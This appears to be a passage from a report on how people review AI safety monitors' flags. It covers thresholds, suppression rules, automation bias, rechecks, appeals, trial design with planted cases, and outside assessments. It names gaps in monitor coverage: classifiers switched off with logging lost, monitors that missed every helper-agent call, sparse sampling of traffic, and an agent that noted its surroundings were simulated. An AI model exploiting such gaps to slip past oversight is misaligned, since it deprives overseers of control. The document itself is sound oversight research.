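Reviewers give verdicts only on what the monitor flags. Suppose it flags everything that scores at least 0.90. The team can count the upheld flags that scored below 0.95 to see how many it would lose by raising the threshold to 0.95. It can't tell how many it would gain by lowering the threshold to 0.85, because nobody has judged the conversations that scored between 0.85 and 0.90. A team that relies on its own verdicts will therefore find plenty of evidence for raising the threshold and none for lowering it.

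Retraining can make this worse if the team uses unflagged conversations as examples of harmless behaviour, because that trains the monitor to treat the attacks it missed as harmless.

Reviewers' verdicts on flags can also be wrong. In the earlier example of 10,090 flags, reviewers made few mistakes but still upheld 500 false flags along with 81 true ones. If the team retrained the monitor on those verdicts, 86% of the examples labeled harmful would be harmless.

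Some of these mistakes may come from the monitor itself. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) studied reviewers at a company that generates video adverts. AI judges flagged scenes in which the product looked wrong, such as one where the trousers had gained a pocket. On 60 adverts, most reviewers who saw these findings marked the product wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who saw the same adverts without the findings marked 26% on average. One of the two reviewed the adverts both ways and marked 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without.

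This doesn't prove that the findings misled anyone, because some defects are easy to miss and obvious once somebody points them out. Agarwaal and colleagues can't say how many of the extra marks were right. Reviewers accepted 75% of the product findings, but only 46% of that judge's flags were right on a separate set of scenes. The people who labelled those scenes had not seen the judge's output. The adverts in the main study probably had more defects, so the two figures may be compatible.

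Reviewers who can't see the monitor's findings may mark less and work faster as they go. Without the findings, the reviewer who worked both ways marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 adverts and 12% in the last 20, while the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings, the same person's rate stayed between 50% and 61%. So before a team retrains the monitor on reviewers' verdicts, two people should label a sample from the full transcripts, in short sessions, without seeing the score, the written reason or each other's answers.

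### Suppression rules

A suppression rule hides matching flags from reviewers, so it can leave the same blind spots as the exclusions security teams add to noisy detection rules.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting with a similar effect stopped Anthropic's classifiers from running on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people held some 133 million exchanges with its models on those platforms in that period. The setting, meant only for internal use, switched off both blocking and logging, so no flag from this traffic could reach a reviewer. Anthropic later scanned the stored conversations. People audited 62 that the scan flagged and found no misuse that gave an attacker usable help.

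The loss of logging was more avoidable. A suppression rule should keep flags out of the queue but still save them, so that someone can read a sample each month. The rule also needs an owner, an expiry date and a condition that users can't fake.

A team can test a rule on old flags before switching it on. Suppose the rule would have removed 400 of last month's flags, and reviewers had dismissed every one. Up to about 0.7% of the flags it removes could still be true, which would mean hiding about three true flags every month. That may be acceptable for spam but far too many for biological weapons. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic occasionally skips this kind of test, updating the filters behind its agent monitor without evaluating the effect on recall.

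### Rechecking dismissed and unflagged cases

To find wrongly dismissed flags, a second reviewer can judge a random sample of all dismissed flags without seeing the first verdict. If 1% of dismissals are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain three mistakes on average, but about one such sample in 20 will contain none.

When harm is very rare, random samples of unflagged traffic seldom include any, so it is better to sample where misses are likely. Suppose 20,000 conversations in a month score just below the threshold, and reviewers read 500 of them and find five harmful ones. That suggests about 200 misses in this range, although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 460. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* says that audits must also include the kinds of cases where the team expects the monitor to fail. For Anthropic's agent monitor, one such kind would be sessions in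 which the agent wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

This work needs more than one reviewer per case. When several reviewers saw the same advert, 90% of the product faults that the AI judge had not flagged were noticed by only one reviewer, compared with 12% of the faults it had flagged.

Some traffic never gets a score. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's monitors for internal traffic read 25% of high-impact actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic in which a model uses tools, and 0.02% of most of the rest. A sample drawn from just below the threshold can't reveal anything about the sessions that no monitor read.

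Stored transcripts at least let a company look again later, as Anthropic did when it searched 481 million of them. Even so, an incident from January came to light only in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

If rechecks show that a monitor has got worse, the team can recalibrate its scores, add a fixed rule for the cases it misses, send more flags to people, or stop using it for some kinds of traffic.

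### Appeals

Rechecks of dismissed flags can't find wrongly banned users, but those users can appeal. According to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*, the company may tell a user the details of its decision and the reasons for it, and reverses the decision if an appeal succeeds. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* page sets a target of 10 business days for appeals, or longer for complex cases. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* explains that a banned Claude user has to log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form.

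Anthropic also publishes how many bans it overturns:

| Company and period | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The rise in the last row could come from Anthropic's monitors getting worse, from mistaken bans over location, or from more generous reviews of appeals. The figures can't show which. Anthropic bans people for misuse, for breaking its terms of service, and for using Claude from an unsupported country, and it doesn't publish separate figures for each.

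The figures also don't show what share of all bans were wrong. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and the 42,000 overturned bans are 0.4% of those. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. The true number is probably well below that, because innocent people have more reason to appeal, but many of them also give up or open another account.

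OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* gives no reversal rate and refers readers to separate data files for complaints.

Reversals are much more common on large online platforms. *DSA Appeals*, one person's analysis of the reports that EU law requires, calculates that platforms reversed 39% of the decisions they reviewed after a complaint. Jahangir reports in *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* that an independent appeals body overturned more than three quarters of about 1,500 decisions. People choose which disputes to pursue, so neither figure is an error rate. But they suggest that a company shouldn't take its own low reversal rate as proof of accuracy unless an outsider checks a sample.

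The person reviewing an appeal should read the case evidence and whatever the user adds before reading the monitor's argument. Each overturned ban should go back into the records with a reason code. Appeals correct only wrongful bans, because nobody appeals against a flag that a reviewer wrongly dismissed.

Developers whose agents trigger a false flag have less recourse. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* guide says there is no general way to resume a conversation after the monitor has stopped it, and that the agent's earlier actions remain in place. The developer has to compare what the agent did with what it was meant to do, which can take an afternoon even if OpenAI later agrees that the flag was false.

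### A trial for people who review AI flags

None of this shows whether a better justification would have prevented the mistakes. There seems to be no published trial that compares different justifications for AI monitors' flags by testing them on the people who review those flags. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) go further in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, stating that nobody has run, or at least publicly shared, a controlled test of how well these reviewers catch problems. They work at Apollo Research, which has tested automatic reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in real agent sessions.

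The closest evidence comes from people checking an agent's work without a monitor's help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors when they saw a long record of the agent's steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. As in the fraud trials, people's confidence would have been a poor measure of their accuracy.

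A better trial can borrow its design from the second fraud trial, which used real analysts, the real fraud rate and placebo explanations. Software would assign each flag at random to one of five displays:

| Display | What the reviewer sees besides the score |
|---|---|
| Score only | Nothing |
| Evidence | Quoted passages and the rule that applies |
| Written reason | The monitor's argument |
| Both | Quoted passages, the rule and the argument |
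| Placebo | Random passages from the same session, equally long |

Reviewers could open the full transcript whichever display they saw. If the placebo did as well as the quoted evidence, the choice of passages would not explain any benefit.

The trial needs true cases that the researchers know about in advance, because otherwise nobody can count the ones that reviewers miss. These could come from past incidents or from staff who deliberately tested the system. Each case should go through the live monitor before it reaches reviewers, so that it comes with the justification the monitor would really produce, including any faults. Pistillo and colleagues describe similar tests in airports and medical laboratories. The US Transportation Security Administration adds images of fictitious weapons to screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the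 tester knows.

Planted cases make true flags more common, which could change how reviewers behave. If 1 in 100 ordinary flags is true, adding one planted case per 100 flags raises the rate only to about 2%, so true flags stay rare. Reviewers may still recognise a test and try harder, so the results will probably slightly overstate how well they normally perform. The software must also intercept verdicts on planted cases before anyone calls the police.

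For the real flags, a panel would read a sample of full transcripts without the monitor's output and decide which were false. The team could then measure four things:

- The time per flag should include any time that a senior colleague spends on it after an escalation.
- Missed true flags are the known true cases that reviewers dismiss.
- Wrongly upheld flags are the false ones that reviewers act on.
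- Escalations need a separate count, because a display could make reviewers look accurate simply by leading them to pass every hard case to someone else.

The researchers could also ask reviewers how confident they were, to see whether a display makes people more sure of wrong verdicts. They should split the results by whether the monitor's written reason was correct, since automation bias is harmful when the reason is wrong, which will be most of the time in a queue of mostly false flags.

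### How many flags a trial needs

Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of true flags with the score alone, and the team wants to detect a rise to 85%. The usual formula for the number of true flags in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two recognition rates, 0.80 and 0.85. The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The result is 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900.

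| Rise to detect | True flags per display | All flags per display, if 10% are true |
|---|---|---|
| From 80% to 90% | 200 | 2,000 |
| From 80% to 85% | 900 | 9,000 |
| From 80% to 82% | 6,000 | 60,000 |

The fraud trial was far smaller than this, with about 70 fraudulent payments per display. Reviewing 9,000 flags at five minutes each takes 750 hours, so five displays would take 3,750 hours, or about two years of one person's work. Comparing three displays with the score alone would also make a false result more likely, because each comparison could produce one by chance. Correcting for that raises the 900 to about 1,200.

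Giving each display its own group of reviewers would require a much larger test, because some reviewers are better at the job than others. If each reviewer judged 50 true flags, and differences between reviewers accounted for just 5% of the variation in results, the 900 would grow to about 3,100. Assigning displays flag by flag avoids most of this increase, since every reviewer then uses every display. But it can't reveal habits that take months to form, such as no longer opening the transcript, so the most promising display also needs a longer test on its own.

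Few AI companies review enough flags to run this test as part of their normal work. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors now flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, but people still read only about 50. At that pace, the 9,000 reviews needed to test a single display would take almost three and a half years. Anthropic would have to pay extra reviewers to work through stored flags, or look only for large effects.

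### When a justification is worth its cost

Suppose a justification adds 15 seconds per flag, reviewers cost 60 dollars an hour, and 10% of flags are true. Suppose also that it raises the share of true flags that reviewers recognise by two percentage points. For every 100 flags:

1. The extra time is 1,500 seconds, which costs 25 dollars.
2. Ten flags are true, and reviewers recognise 2% more of those, which is 0.2 extra cases.
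3. Each extra case costs 25 / 0.2, or 125 dollars.

The justification pays if a missed case costs more than 125 dollars. In general, the break-even cost of a miss is:

extra cost per flag / (precision × rise in recognition)

At the 0.9% precision of the earlier example, the same justification pays for itself only if a miss costs more than about 1,400 dollars, which is still far less than a stolen customer database would cost.

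A full calculation also includes the cost of wrongly upheld flags. If persuasive reasons led reviewers to uphold one more in every 100 false flags, the 90 false flags would produce 0.9 extra wrong verdicts. At 50 dollars each, they would add 45 dollars and raise the break-even cost of a miss from 125 to 350 dollars.

The two-point rise in this example is too small for most trials to detect. With 900 true flags per display, a measured rise of two points could reflect anything from a fall of about 1.6 points to a rise of about 5.6. For severe harms, a team may reasonably adopt a justification on this evidence if it takes little effort to add and wrongly upheld flags haven't increased, while continuing to track the results.

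### When the queue is full

The cost rule assumes that the company can pay for the extra 15 seconds of reviewer time. If reviewers can't finish the queue, spending that time means they read fewer flags.

A team with 100 hours a day can review 1,200 flags at five minutes each. If 10% of the flags are true and reviewers recognise 80% of those, they catch 96 cases. With the justification adding 15 seconds to each review, they get through 1,143 flags, and at 82% recognition they catch about 94. The justification is then a net loss however harmful a miss is. Each review takes 5% longer, so recognition would have to rise by 5%, from 80% to 84%, for the team to catch 96 again.

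The result also depends on the order of the queue. If the team reads the highest-scoring flags first, the 57 it no longer reaches are the least likely to be true. If only 2% of those are true, the team loses about one true flag, still reads about 119, and catches about 97 of them, so the justification helps again.

Queues can also fill suddenly. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that sets off 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review 50 a week. At that rate, clearing them would take nearly two years. Staff would surely work faster in an emergency, but a display that works well on a quiet day might take too long to use. Trials should therefore include some sessions with more flags than reviewers can finish.

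### What outside assessors could check

A company has little reason to publish a trial in which its reviewers did badly. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed that AI companies host embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get the kind of access that employees have. The proposal includes several checks on flags and their review:

- Assessors could run agent traffic through the live system to see whether a monitor reads it, and examine the rules that send some traffic to weaker monitors.
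- They could read a sample of flagged sessions to check the company's reported false positive rate.
- They could count how many flags later filters discard before a person sees them.
- They could examine which flags reach reviewers, how quickly, and what happened after past incidents.
- During a model's training, they could check whether flags reach people early enough to affect the run, and re-examine the flagged tasks themselves.

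Charnock and colleagues want assessors to work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one person from the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's agent monitors. The monitors missed every call that an agent made to a helper agent. METR's account doesn't mention checking escalation or human review.

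Pistillo and colleagues would add two measurements that cover the reviewers. One is the share of planted flaws that both the monitors and the reviewers miss. The other is the time from an agent's action to the fix, including the wait for a flag, the wait for a reviewer and the time needed to act. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Almost all of the delay came after the flag reached a person, so a faster monitor would have made little difference. A clearer justification might have helped, or the reviewer may have understood the problem at once but lacked the authority to stop the run. An assessor could find out which by interviewing the reviewer and reading the flag.
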